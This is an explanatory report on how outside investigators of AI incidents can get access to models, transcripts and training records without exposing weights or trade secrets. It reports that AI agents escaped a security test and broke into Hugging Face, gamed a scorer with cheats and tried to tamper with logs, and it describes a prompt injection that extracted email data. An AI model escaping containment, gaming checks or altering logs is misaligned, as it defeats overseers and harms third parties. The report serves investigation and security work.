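# Keeping AI model weights and trade secrets secure during an incident investigation

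## What an investigator needs and what a developer has to protect

When an AI system causes serious harm, or someone claims that it has, a person or body outside the company that trained and holds the model (the developer) may investigate. The investigator needs to run the model, read the records of what it did and learn how the developer made it. But the model, records and methods are among the developer's most valuable assets, and some of them would be dangerous in the hands of a criminal or a hostile state. Each additional person or machine with access to them increases the risk of a leak.

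The conflict became practical in July 2026, when AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own by operating software) at OpenAI escaped from an internal security test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, and OpenAI took at least a week to realise that its own models were responsible. One of those models was an unreleased research prototype, so an outsider who wanted to examine it had to ask OpenAI.

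### What the developer holds

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, stored as a file. Anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model, so a thief gets the product of the training without paying for it. The thief also escapes the developer's monitoring and the filters that check inputs and outputs on the developer's servers, and can train the copy further until it stops refusing harmful requests. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a malicious tester who uses a "helpful-only" model, one not trained to refuse requests, to help with a cyberattack. A thief with the weights could do the same unmonitored, and the developer could not recall the copy.

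A transcript is the record of one model run: the inputs, the outputs, the tool calls (commands that the model sends to other software) and, where the developer keeps it, the model's written reasoning. A stolen transcript can harm third parties as well as the developer. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) notes that activity logs may contain users' personal information. A transcript of an attack may also contain the details needed to repeat it. The agents in the Hugging Face case found a software flaw unknown to its maker and compromised credentials on four further platforms, and the transcript of such a run may give a thief both the flaw and the credentials in usable form.

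Investigators and developers both value a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces on its way to an answer or an action. This text can state a plan explicitly. Ezell and colleagues cite OpenAI models that reasoned about cheating a test before they cheated, but also warn that the text does not always reflect the process that produced the action. Developers have reason to protect it because a rival company could train its own model on a large collection of it and so imitate how the original works through problems, without access to the weights.

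Training records cover the data, the feedback from human raters, the learning methods and the log of changes between versions. An investigator is most likely to find the origin of a model's recurring bad behavior in these records. If they leaked, competitors could copy how the developer selects data, as Charnock and colleagues note, and attackers could study the hostile prompts the developer uses to train and test its safeguards.

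All of this material contains trade secrets. A trade secret is information that has value because it is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Some trade secrets, such as the proportions of a data mix, are short enough for a visitor to memorize and take away without copying a file. The requirement to take reasonable steps gives the developer a legal reason for caution as well as a commercial one, because a company that hands material over without conditions may struggle to claim later that it was protecting a secret.

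### Why anyone outside should look

The developer already has the evidence and the engineers who understand it. If others could rely on its findings, the developer could investigate itself, which would avoid the problem of leaks.

Outsiders mostly cannot tell whether a developer has a good reason for keeping details of an incident confidential. Ezell and colleagues write that developers have poor incentives to share some of their findings, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that outsiders are right to be sceptical of companies that check their own work. The paper also accepts that many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential, so it calls for auditors with deep and secure access rather than simply for publication. After the Hugging Face breach, US Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI, quoting a staff member who had told *Time* that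 "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while". He asked for a list of those incidents and asked whether OpenAI had restricted what its outside investigators could see. His questions do not prove concealment, but only OpenAI could answer them. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams said that no government agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate, and that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had done so with OpenAI's consent.

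The opposite distortion, exaggeration, gets less attention. A developer may exaggerate an incident because a frightening model also seems impressive, or because alarm helps it argue for rules that smaller rivals could not afford to follow. A government may exaggerate or invent an incident to justify emergency powers over models and the companies that own them. This is an argument from incentives. The Hugging Face breach was not invented, since the victim had its own logs and went to the police, but it does show how quickly proposals for new powers can follow a claim. On July 23, days after OpenAI's disclosure, Reuters (2026) reported that lawmakers had proposed an "AI Kill Switch Act" that would let federal authorities halt AI models. The outside investigators did not publish their findings until August 26. If the incident had stayed inside OpenAI's test environment, there would have been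 no victim to confirm it, and the only evidence would have been OpenAI's own records.

People can also overstate an incident sincerely. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports one expert's objection that the phrase "going rogue" hides the human decisions behind such events, since developers had built these agents to find software exploits and had put them in flawed or permissive environments. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing organisation Apollo Research, reads the same incidents differently, as cases in which agents from several developers repeatedly took routes that their operators had not authorised. The essay *If we had a misalignment warning shot* gives a reason for patience, which is that researchers who investigated worrying behaviour by a model have largely found benign explanations. An investigator therefore needs enough access to report that less happened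 than people feared. If the developer chose what the investigator saw, that finding is harder to defend than an alarming one.

### Access before a release and after an incident

The terms for describing access come from pre-release model testing. Charnock and colleagues distinguish three levels. With black-box access, an outsider sends inputs to a model and sees only its outputs, sometimes including the chain of thought. With grey-box access, the outsider can view or change some of the model's internals, for example by reading the probabilities it assigned to each possible next word or by training it further on chosen examples (fine-tuning). With white-box access, the outsider can view or change all of the internals, including the activations (the numbers computed inside the model as it processes an input) and the gradients (which indicate how each weight would have to change to alter the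 result).

They then combine depth with information and time into three access levels:

- **AL1** joins black-box access to minimal information. The evaluator can query the model, including versions without refusal training, read the chain of thought and switch the safety filters on and off. The developer supplies the system prompt (its standing instructions to the model) and outlines of the training topics and safeguards.
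- **AL2** adds grey-box tools, among them fine-tuning and word probabilities, together with the settings under which the deployed model runs and a detailed description of the developer's own test methods.
- **AL3** adds white-box access, a detailed breakdown of the training data and the full internal test reports.

AL1 and AL2 come with at least 20 working days, and AL3 comes with more. Charnock and colleagues match the levels to three standards of "appropriate" access in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, though they admit the code is open to interpretation. In January 2026, they described white-box access for outside evaluators as untried on closed models.

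No level of access includes a copy of the weights. Even white-box work can go through an interface to the developer's servers, so the weights stay there. Deeper access still brings risk, because an evaluator can work backwards from what the interface returns. Word probabilities can reveal a model's size and architecture, and activations and gradients might let an evaluator recover some of the weights.

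An evaluator before release wants to know what a model could do if pushed. An incident investigator needs to know what one version of the model did on one occasion, and the access levels fit that task badly. AL3 includes transcripts only from the developer's own tests, so an investigator with only AL3 access could study the model in detail and still not know what it did during the incident.

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) describes the differences from the perspective of criminal and technical forensics. The investigator has to reconstruct the model as it was at the time of the incident, along with its system prompt, the documents it could access and the software around it. The developer may have updated or withdrawn the model since then. Because a model's output is partly random, even a faithful reconstruction may not repeat the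 behaviour. The findings must also withstand a challenge in court or before a regulator, so the investigator needs a record of who handled each piece of evidence.

Some of that evidence disappears quickly. Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank it in nine layers by how fast it decays. The working memory of the AI chips is the shortest-lived, and the next request may overwrite it. The full text the model was working from when it acted usually vanishes with the request unless someone logged it. Stored logs last longer, and weights and training data last longest. The most durable evidence, which is often the best for explaining a cause, therefore stays with the developer, while the party that suffered the harm may have little beyond the outputs. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, kept inputs and outputs for only 30 days by default, and that it and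 OpenAI offered some customers agreements under which they stored nothing. Unless the developer is told early to preserve its logs, they could be gone before a five-week negotiation over access ends.

"Grey-box" has different meanings in these two bodies of work. Dehghantanha and Homayoun use it for access to logs, prompts and deployment records without access to the model's internals. Charnock and colleagues use it for partial access to the internals. An investigator who has every log but can only query the model therefore has grey-box access by Dehghantanha and Homayoun's definition and black-box access by Charnock and colleagues' definition.

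### Five questions and the access each one needs

An investigator needs to know exactly which version of a model ran, because a developer can change a model without changing its name and can route requests among several models. From outside, an investigator usually sees only a version label that the developer reports. A hash, a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any part of the file changes, is stronger evidence. If a hash was recorded at the time of the incident, the investigator can check whether it matches the file under examination. A match still doesn't show that this file produced the harmful output. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for "model version attestation", a verifiable and dated link between a behaviour and the version, settings and documents behind it, which they list as a capability the field lacks.

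Complete transcripts show what an AI system did, and the weights add nothing to that record. Ezell and colleagues recommend separate logs for each component of an agent, because the model's output passes through filters and other software before it has any effect. Their example of missing records is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant that let hidden instructions in an email extract private data. The public notices describe the flaw but omit the prompts, reasoning and outputs that would show how and why the assistant complied.

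To find out whether a model would repeat the behaviour, investigators have to run the same version many times in the same or similar conditions, because a single rerun may differ by chance. METR, a nonprofit that tests the most capable AI models, published a proposal on July 28, 2026 on how outsiders could investigate such incidents. According to The Decoder's summary, METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved, reproduce the behaviour, and find out whether the agent would have gone further in other circumstances. Query-only access can support a first answer, but investigators using it can miss behaviour that deeper access would reveal.

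To find out why a model acted as it did, an investigator can start with its chain of thought and with reruns that change one condition at a time. If the behaviour stops when the investigator removes a particular instruction, that instruction may have caused it. Early accounts of the Hugging Face breach said the agents were trying to steal test solutions. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents had a universal cheat within four hours and then spent days trying to make the scorer accept cheats. An investigator would look for a different cause and remedy depending on which account they read.

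An investigator also needs to know how training produced the immediate motive. METR asks for interviews with staff and automated searches of the training data to see how often similar incidents occurred there. For a more thorough inquiry, it suggests ablation tests, which involve removing part of the training data and studying how the resulting behaviour changes. Even complete access may not reveal the cause. OpenAI had such access when an update in April 2025 made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering, but it could say only that several changes in combination "may have played a part". Dehghantanha and Homayoun likewise treat the results of white-box techniques as indicators of a cause, not automatic proof.

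An investigator needs to know whether the records are genuine, and access to the model, however deep, can't establish that. The developer usually writes the logs, stores them and hands them over, so it could alter or omit some. The agents might also interfere with them. Greenblatt reports that those in the Hugging Face case tried to tamper with logs. An investigator therefore needs copies that were hashed soon after the event, so that later changes can be detected, and at least one record from outside the developer's control, such as the victim's own logs. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits, and an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level. In January 2026, they judged that the top two levels were not yet feasible.

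Dehghantanha and Homayoun find no agreed evidentiary standards in this field, so the minimum requirements in the table combine what they, Ezell and colleagues, and METR ask for.

| Question | Minimum access to the model | Minimum records | What would strengthen the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which model ran? | A hash of the weights, computed where the file sits | Version and routing logs from the time of the incident | A signed link, made at the time, between the output and the version |
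| What did it do? | None | Full transcripts, system prompts, tool calls and logs of the surrounding software | Logs held by the victim or another outside party |
| Would it do it again? | Black-box: repeated runs of the exact version with its original tools and settings | Enough of the transcript to rebuild the situation | Grey-box or white-box tests |
| Why did it do it? | Black-box with the chain of thought, and reruns that change one condition at a time | Change logs, searches of training data, staff interviews | White-box examination; retraining without the suspect data |
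| Are the records genuine? | None | Early hashes and one record outside the developer's control | Hardware-signed proof of what ran |

An investigator's access affects both what they can find and how confident they can be in it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun work through an invented case in which a financial firm's AI assistant begins to steer clients towards a fraudulent product. The model's provider has the weights and the fine-tuning data, and traces the behaviour to poisoned training examples with high confidence. The firm has logs but no access to the model's internals, and reaches medium confidence. A regulator with only the outputs can show that the behaviour is systematic, but cannot tell whether the fault lies in the model or in what someone fed it. The case illustrates their scheme and does not measure how often each party would be right.

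Nothing in the minimum access column requires the investigator to have a copy of the weights, but this is true only if the investigator can trust the output of the developer's machines.

### Four arrangements

Four arrangements give an investigator access while limiting the danger of theft and leaks. They differ in how far the weights travel.

With **remote query-only access**, the weights stay on the developer's machines, and the investigator sends inputs from elsewhere and reads the outputs. The developer runs the connection and decides which versions, settings and records the investigator can access.

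In an **on-site inspection**, the weights stay with the developer, and the investigator examines the model and records at the developer's premises, on machines the developer controls. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt worked this way for METR, spending a total of six days at OpenAI, as described in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

A secure enclave is a protected part of a processor that runs agreed code on data the machine's operator is not meant to be able to read. The weights enter the enclave in encrypted form. The hardware issues an attestation, a signed statement of which code and data the enclave has loaded, which both sides can check before the tests begin.

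Under **time-limited custody**, the investigator keeps a copy of the weights on separate, secured machines outside the developer's control for an agreed period. The investigator must then return or destroy the copy and account for any others made during that time.

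## How holding the evidence makes an investigator a target

In all four arrangements, the investigator has something worth stealing. An investigator who takes custody holds sensitive material including the weights. A remote investigator may have only a login, transcripts and whatever the developer's staff explained in interviews. Outsiders can steal this material, the investigator's own people can leak it, and a government or rival company behind the investigator can use the inquiry to spy on the developer.

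### Theft by outsiders

METR, which sent investigators to OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach, had already dealt with two attacks on its own systems that year. METR (2026) published an account of them on August 31, five days after the findings on OpenAI's agents came out. It sorts the data it works with into four categories, from least to most sensitive:

1. Published data, such as transcripts and test results that anyone can read.
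2. Generic model access: unpublished results and transcripts that involve only public models, and the keys to those models.
3. Sensitive model access: outputs of private models or outputs that include a hidden chain of thought, and the keys to unreleased models or to models without their usual safeguards.
4. Highly sensitive information, such as a developer's architectures, training processes, release dates and internal incidents.

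METR keeps the last two categories behind information barriers, so only some of its staff can access them. An incident investigation mostly involves information from those two categories.

In March 2026, an attacker stole an API key, which lets software run a model on the key owner's account, from a METR researcher's personal server. The researcher, who had no access to sensitive data, had been running AI agents on the server, which was rented from Amazon. The researcher had deliberately put it on the public internet behind a Google login, but the application, built largely by prompting an AI, had a flaw that silently turned the login off, so anyone could reach the server for several days. METR suspects that the attacker was searching lists of newly registered websites for names that suggested AI agents. The attacker asked an agent on the server for its key, installed a second credential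 to be able to return later, and used the key on public models for three weeks.

The stolen usage would have cost about $600,000 at commercial rates. The developer had given METR the credits for free, so nobody lost that amount in cash, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits*.

METR overlooked the theft for three weeks partly because its large tests consume huge volumes of text, and its tests of unreleased models produce so many odd error messages that staff had learned to ignore them. Its internal dashboard did not show everyone the requests that the developer had refused for exceeding usage limits. Nobody was paying a bill, and the developer offered no way to cap spending on that kind of key. An incident investigator would have the same difficulty noticing a theft, since rerunning a model thousands of times to see whether it repeats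 a behaviour produces traffic much like a thief's.

The second incident was more deliberate. In early May, METR received a warning that hackers were targeting it. They seemed to want money and may have been seeking access to frontier models. They scanned METR's newly launched services, tried passwords leaked from other sites, requested login tokens and sent phishing messages to staff. They used AI agents for much of the search for flaws.

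METR had meanwhile exposed some of its own data by mistake. Its public website for viewing transcripts let visitors send read-only queries to a database. By default the queries reached only published material, but a bug also gave access to unpublished test results. METR had meant to keep output from sensitive models out of the database, but some had got in. An independent security researcher found and reported the bug, and METR took the service down and paid a bounty. The attackers had probed the same service in passing. METR found no sign that they had discovered the bug, and it argues that to get the sensitive transcripts they would have had to exploit the bug, identify the transcripts and download them without triggering a single error message.

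After the warning, METR shut down nearly all its public services and temporarily cut off its own staff's access to sensitive data. An attacker can therefore delay an investigation without stealing anything. A few days later, METR restored the faulty service, still unaware of the bug.

METR has since made these changes:

- It moved its public applications into an environment separate from its internal systems.
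- It tightened its rules on putting METR credentials or data on personal machines, and it now reviews the security of any application that a researcher wants to make public.
- It added spending alerts where developers allow them, monitors keys for unusual use, logs more activity and gives credentials shorter lives.
- It hired a security lead, plans to hire a full-time security engineer and bought more help from Calif, its outside security consultant.

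As far as METR knows, nobody stole anything from its two sensitive categories, and it calls the incidents near-misses. This is METR's own account, although Calif checked the findings on the March theft, and several AI companies saw the text before publication and prompted minor wording changes. The May exposure came from a system built to share evidence with the public. An investigator who wants others to check its findings will often need such a system close to its confidential files.

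A state can put far more resources into such an attack. In April 2018, four officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, travelled to The Hague to break into the network of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which investigates chemical attacks internationally. The OPCW was then working on the poisoning of the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England and on a suspected chemical attack in Douma, Syria. The Dutch defence ministry said that October that the officers had parked a hire car next to the OPCW's headquarters with Wi-Fi interception equipment in the boot. Dutch military intelligence caught them on April 13 and expelled them. On one officer's laptop, the Dutch found traces of an operation in Malaysia against the inquiry into the shooting down of flight MH17.

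According to a US Department of Justice indictment published on the same day in October, the team planned to go on to Spiez in Switzerland, where a laboratory analysed samples for the OPCW. The indictment also describes GRU officers breaking into anti-doping officials' accounts through the Wi-Fi at the officials' hotels. In an AI investigation, the contractor who helps to read the logs is comparable to the laboratory, and the laptop that a team member takes home from the developer's office is comparable to the hotel.

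### Leaks by the investigator's own people

Anyone an investigator gives access to the material can leak it for money, out of loyalty to someone else, because they believe the public should know, or through careless talk.

The best-known leak of a model's weights began with an authorised release. In February 2023, Meta offered LLaMA, then among the most capable language models, to approved outside researchers. Within about a week, someone had put the complete weights on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) classes the leak as accidental because Meta had not meant to publish the model, and attributes it to human and technical errors and weak protection. Whoever uploaded the weights, however, did so deliberately. RAND, a US research organisation, called the leak irreversible in a 2024 study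 on protecting model weights. Meta openly released the weights of the next version, Llama 2, in July 2023, and LLaMA is now far behind the frontier. The leak still matters here because every approved researcher received a full copy, so one disobedient or careless recipient was enough to expose the weights.

RAND counts a second, arguable case. In January 2024, the chief executive of Mistral, a French developer, confirmed that one of its models had leaked, and he blamed an employee of an early-access customer.

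Methods leak more easily than models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), asked 20 specialists how an adversary might obtain a developer's techniques. The specialists were most concerned about human intelligence, meaning information obtained from people. Their worries included bribery, extortion and employees who give things away in casual conversation, in conference talks or on social occasions. They thought even the least capable attackers could exploit former employees and social engineering (tricking staff into helping). An investigator's staff may later work for one of the developer's rivals and take what they remember with them.

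Hurel and colleagues cite two cases. US prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing trade secrets about the hardware and software behind the company's AI supercomputers. Business Insider reported that a contractor for Anthropic had left a folder open to anyone online, with guidance on which websites to use in fine-tuning Anthropic's models. There is no evidence that anyone misused the folder. The contractor is more like an investigator than the Google employee is, because it was an outside firm with a legitimate reason to hold part of the developer's method but without the developer's security team.

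### A state or rival behind the investigator

In the 1990s, a government used an international inspectorate as cover for espionage. The United Nations set up a special commission, UNSCOM, in 1991 to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles. UNSCOM relied on governments for staff, equipment and intelligence. On March 2, 1999, Barton Gellman, citing US government employees and documents, reported in *The Washington Post* that US intelligence services had for three years, without UNSCOM's knowledge, placed agents and hidden eavesdropping equipment in its operations and used them to listen to the Iraqi military.

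Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying and used the accusation to obstruct them. The disclosure gave some support to a claim that many had considered an excuse. UNSCOM had left Iraq in December 1998 and never returned. The UN replaced it a year later with a body whose inspectors were UN employees, whereas many of UNSCOM's had been on loan from governments.

An AI investigation offers a government similar opportunities. An intelligence service could exploit unfixed software flaws revealed in a cyberattack's transcripts, and a state-backed developer could learn from the training records. The investigator may have permission to see all of this, so a security system that looks for intruders would not flag the access. RAND's list of ways to steal weights includes access approved by the organisation that holds them. RAND also warns that companies will have much more difficulty protecting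 weights in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power for domestic operations.

Governments already treat access to models as a matter of national security. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, reports that on June 12, 2026, the US commerce secretary ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, including that of its own foreign employees. Anthropic suspended access for every customer to be sure of complying. Such an order could remove half of an investigator's team in the middle of an inquiry, and the government issuing it would gain influence over who investigates. The paper also observes that independent testing organisations have begun to lean towards national-security institutions, so a foreign developer could reasonably ask who will receive their findings.

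RUSI contrasts secret terms of access with published ones. An American executive order of June 2026 provides for a voluntary government preview of models that cross a classified threshold. The European Union's AI Act states publicly when the AI Office may demand information, test a model or appoint independent experts to test it. Published terms do not prevent spying, but a developer can hold the investigator to them. RUSI adds that developers are still reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator and can act on what it learns.

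A rival company could gain from an investigation in the same way, for example through an investigator it funds or a consultant who also works for it. It might not need the weights. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have used large-scale automated querying to distil OpenAI's models, which means training a new model on their answers. Hurel and colleagues note that OpenAI alleged abuse of ordinary customer access, not a break-in. An investigator with access to the chain of thought and permission to send unlimited queries would have better material for distillation than any customer.

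### What each kind of access puts at risk

Hurel and colleagues, writing for RUSI in May 2026, sorted the security risks of outside access into seven categories:

- Model theft, either by copying the weights or by distillation.
- Capability reconstruction, in which an adversary learns enough about the developer's process to build a similar model.
- Model manipulation, which changes the model itself, for instance by planting a hidden trigger.
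- Jailbreaks and other ways round the safety controls, which leave the model unchanged.
- Accidental exposure.
- Credential compromise, meaning the theft or misuse of logins and keys.
- Access persistence, in which a login keeps working after the authorised period ends and someone exploits it.

They treat weaponisation, the use of a model to cause harm in the world, as a possible outcome of the others. In an incident investigation, manipulating the model also means tampering with evidence, because an intruder could remove the harmful behaviour or create it.

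The RUSI matrix then rates each type of access against each risk. "High" means the access is a main mechanism for the attack, which would be much harder without it. "Medium" means the access makes the attack noticeably easier, and "low" means it contributes little or indirectly. The selection below leaves out risks concerning misuse of the model's behaviour. A dash marks combinations the matrix treats as not applicable.

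| Type of access | Model theft | Capability reconstruction | Accidental exposure | Credential compromise | Access persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Querying the model | Medium | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Reading its internals | High | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Changing its internals | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | High |
| Training data | – | High | High | Medium | – |
| Test data and results | – | Medium | High | Medium | – |
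| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | High | High |

Every type of access carries some risk. The ability to change a model's internals is the most dangerous overall, while querying the model and viewing its test results are the least. But test results, the closest thing in the matrix to incident transcripts, carry a high risk of accidental exposure, which was the type of mistake METR made in May. The March theft combined credential compromise with access persistence, since the attacker took a key and left a way back in.

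The ratings come from three workshops, published incidents and research, and consultation with 39 experts in total. They do not measure how often such attacks happen. Hurel and colleagues call them indicative and expect others to revise them. Google, which has an interest in how much access outsiders get, supported the project. The study also leaves out regulators and law enforcement, so it contains little about a state that obtains the evidence through its own investigation.

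Its controls assume a contract between the developer and the evaluator. They include logins that expire, hardware security keys, logs of every session, and an assessment of the evaluator's security before access begins. A developer can insist on such an assessment from an evaluator it has invited, but it may have much less influence over an investigator with legal power to demand the evidence.

### How strong the investigator's defences must be

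RAND's 2024 study defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, for comparing defences. Each level is meant to withstand the class of attack with the same number, and the five classes are defined by the people, time and money behind an attack. Each level also includes everything from the levels below.

| Level | Attack it should withstand | Rough resources of the attack | Some measures for protecting weights |
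|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person for several days, up to $1,000 | Access controls and logs, multifactor login |
| SL2 | Opportunistic professionals | One capable hacker for several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers; monitoring of every copy |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals for several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with far less money but real access | Central storage, software interfaces that resist copying, an insider-threat programme |
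| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people for a year, up to $10 million | Isolated storage; limits on data output built into hardware |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people for years, up to $1 billion | No settled standard; may involve cutting systems off from outside networks |

RAND says that a system at SL4 can "likely" thwart most of the attacks in its class, but it is less confident about SL5, the top of the scale, where it says only that a system could "plausibly" claim to do so. The gap between SL3 and SL4 matters for an incident that interests a foreign government, because leading states can each mount more than 100 SL4-class operations a year.

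Nobody outside the developers knows exactly which security level (SL) each has reached. In *Security*, a May talk, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving firmly into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4 and some well below. She stressed that companies do not publish this and that the estimate was her own. She co-leads the SL5 Task Force, about 40 people from across the industry who aim to make SL5 possible for American developers within three years. According to the blog post *Securing AI from exfiltration*, the group has been researching and prototyping ways to turn SL5 into a standard that companies could adopt.

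RAND wrote the levels as benchmarks for developers, and no authority enforces them. METR instead describes its own security by its SOC 2 Type I certification, in which an outside auditor examines the design of an organisation's controls as of a single date. That certification does not translate into a RAND level, but the benchmarks still suggest how handing over evidence adds risk. RAND lists extra, less secure copies of sensitive data and suppliers with access to information as routes for theft, and SL3 includes supply-chain security that matches the organisation's own. If a developer at SL3 gives the weights to an investigator at SL2, a thief needs only to defeat the investigator's security to steal them.

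Even a well-protected second holder adds risk. Suppose that, during an investigation, thieves have a 5% chance of copying the weights from the developer and a 10% chance of copying them from an investigator with its own copy. These figures are invented for illustration. If *d* is the developer's risk, *i* the investigator's, and the two are independent, then

chance of at least one theft = 1 − (1 − *d*)(1 − *i*) = 1 − 0.95 × 0.90 = 14.5%.

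The investigator's copy raises the chance of theft from 5% to 14.5%, and keeping it longer would raise the investigator's risk, *i*, further. A second investigator with another copy and the same 10% risk would bring the total to about 23%. Improving the weaker holder's security helps most. Halving the investigator's risk lowers the original 14.5% to 9.75%, whereas halving the developer's lowers it only to 12.25%.

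The two risks are unlikely to be fully independent, since one campaign might hit both organisations through a flaw in software they share. If the developer's risk stays at 5% and the investigator's at 10%, such overlap lowers the chance of at least one theft. That chance falls to 10% in the extreme case where every theft from the developer comes with a theft from the investigator. A more serious problem is that an intruder who steals the investigator's login might use it to enter the developer's systems, which would raise the developer's risk above 5%.

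The risk has to be assessed separately for each asset. With remote access, the investigator has no copy of the weights, so an intruder who targets the investigator could reach them only through the investigator's connection. The investigator may still have copies of the transcripts, in which case two parties hold them, just as they would if the investigator took custody of the evidence.

### Size protects weights but not secrets

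Model weights have one natural defence, their size. A model with a trillion parameters (the individual learned numbers), stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. A thief would need about 4.4 hours to copy it at 1 gigabit a second, or 18.5 days at 10 megabits a second.

A developer or investigator can therefore make theft slow enough to notice by limiting how fast data can leave the machine that stores the weights. RAND includes hardware-enforced limits of this kind at SL4, and says the size of frontier models makes unauthorised copying easier to monitor or prevent. The limit must account for thieves compressing the weights first. At half a byte per parameter, with some loss of quality, the same model would take about 4.6 days to copy out at 10 megabits a second. The limit also doesn't stop someone from physically stealing the disk.

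A trade secret may fit in a sentence of 200 characters, which is 1,600 bits of plain text, or one ten-billionth of the size of the weights. At 1,000 bits a second, the weights would take about 500 years to send and the sentence less than two seconds. No useful limit on the volume of outgoing data would stop such a leak, because an investigator has to be able to send at least a few sentences out of the room. API keys and passwords are just as small, and even a long transcript is tiny compared with the weights.

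Brass-Gershovich and colleagues find no strong link between how valuable an algorithmic insight is and how easy it is to protect. They use the term for the techniques and design knowledge that improve AI systems. For example, someone could have given away the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in a conversation at a party or an overheard phone call. Thiergart likewise says that an algorithmic secret can be a couple of lines of code. Limits on how much data can be transferred do help protect larger secrets, such as a training system with tens of thousands of lines of code.

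Stolen weights and stolen methods also benefit different thieves. Weights are ready to run, whereas a method is useful only to someone with the computing power, data and engineers to train a model, though they can reuse it for later models. Criminals looking for quick profit would tend to prefer weights or keys, while a rival developer or a state with its own AI programme may gain more from the methods. Protecting the methods also requires protecting the weights, because anyone who obtains the weights can work out some of the techniques behind them.

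For this reason, the 2026 RAND study keeps the 2024 levels for weights, now called weight security levels, and adds five insight security levels. A company may aim for a different level on each scale. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think most frontier developers might already follow much of what the lower insight levels require. At the two highest levels, an organisation might have to put researchers in shielded, isolated facilities and restrict their travel and communication.

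The main principle at every level from the second upwards is compartmentalisation, which means dividing up information so that few people know all of it. An engineer can improve one part of a training system without knowing about the rest, but an investigator who wants to know why a model caused harm may have to connect the training data, the learning methods and the log of changes. The investigator then becomes one of the few people who know how they fit together.

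## Remote query-only access

Remote query-only access is the easiest of the four arrangements to set up, because developers already serve their customers in much the same way. But an ordinary customer account may give investigators the wrong model with the wrong settings, so they and the developer have much to agree on before the first query.

### Setting up the connection

The developer first has to make the right model available, which may be one it has withdrawn or never released. In the Hugging Face case, Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 95% of the attacking agents ran on an unreleased research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) points out that the outside investigators could not query the research model. They could read what it had done but could not test what it would have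 done under other conditions. Even when the developer offers a model, the investigator has only the developer's word that it is the version from the incident.

The developer then issues logins that expire automatically. Charnock and colleagues also recommend limiting each person's permissions to what their role requires.

The safety filters also have to be set as they were during the incident. OpenAI had deliberately turned off GPT-5.6 Sol's cyberattack filters for the security test, so a rerun with them on would create a different situation. Wijk and colleagues thought the filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but the question was outside their agreed scope. Investigators should be able to test this by replaying the same steps with the filters on and off.

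Investigating an agent requires more than a chat window. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents that shared one store of software packages, and the agents found one another through it. An investigator who can only send prompts to a single copy of the model won't see that interaction. Either the developer or the investigator has to rebuild the environment the agents ran in. According to The Decoder, the things METR wants investigators to have include environments for reconstructing incidents.

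Rate limits determine how rare a behaviour the investigator can find. If a model misbehaves in a fraction *p* of runs, and the runs are independent, then

chance of seeing it at least once in *n* runs = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

An investigator needs about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 runs. If the behaviour never appears in those runs, the investigator can say with 95% confidence only that its rate is below about 1 in 1,000 under the conditions tested. Arranging 3,000 runs is easy when each is a short chat, but harder when each lasts several days, as many agent runs did in the Hugging Face case. Charnock and colleagues warn that ordinary rate limits may keep an evaluator from reaching statistically significant results. OpenAI gave METR's team unusually high limits, and the team estimates that it used about $400,000 in free API credits.

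The developer and the investigator should both log the sessions. The developer's log can show whether someone has used the investigator's login for another purpose, and the investigator's log lets others check the findings if the two sides later disagree about what the model returned. The logins may expire before critics read the findings and ask for further tests, so the investigator has reason to negotiate a short second period of access that begins after publication.

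### What a developer can add without moving the weights

The developer can show the investigator the model's raw chain of thought. Charnock and colleagues note that it helps to tell whether a model could not do something or declined to. Wijk and colleagues relied on it to learn why agents joined an attack that the agents recognised as outside their task.

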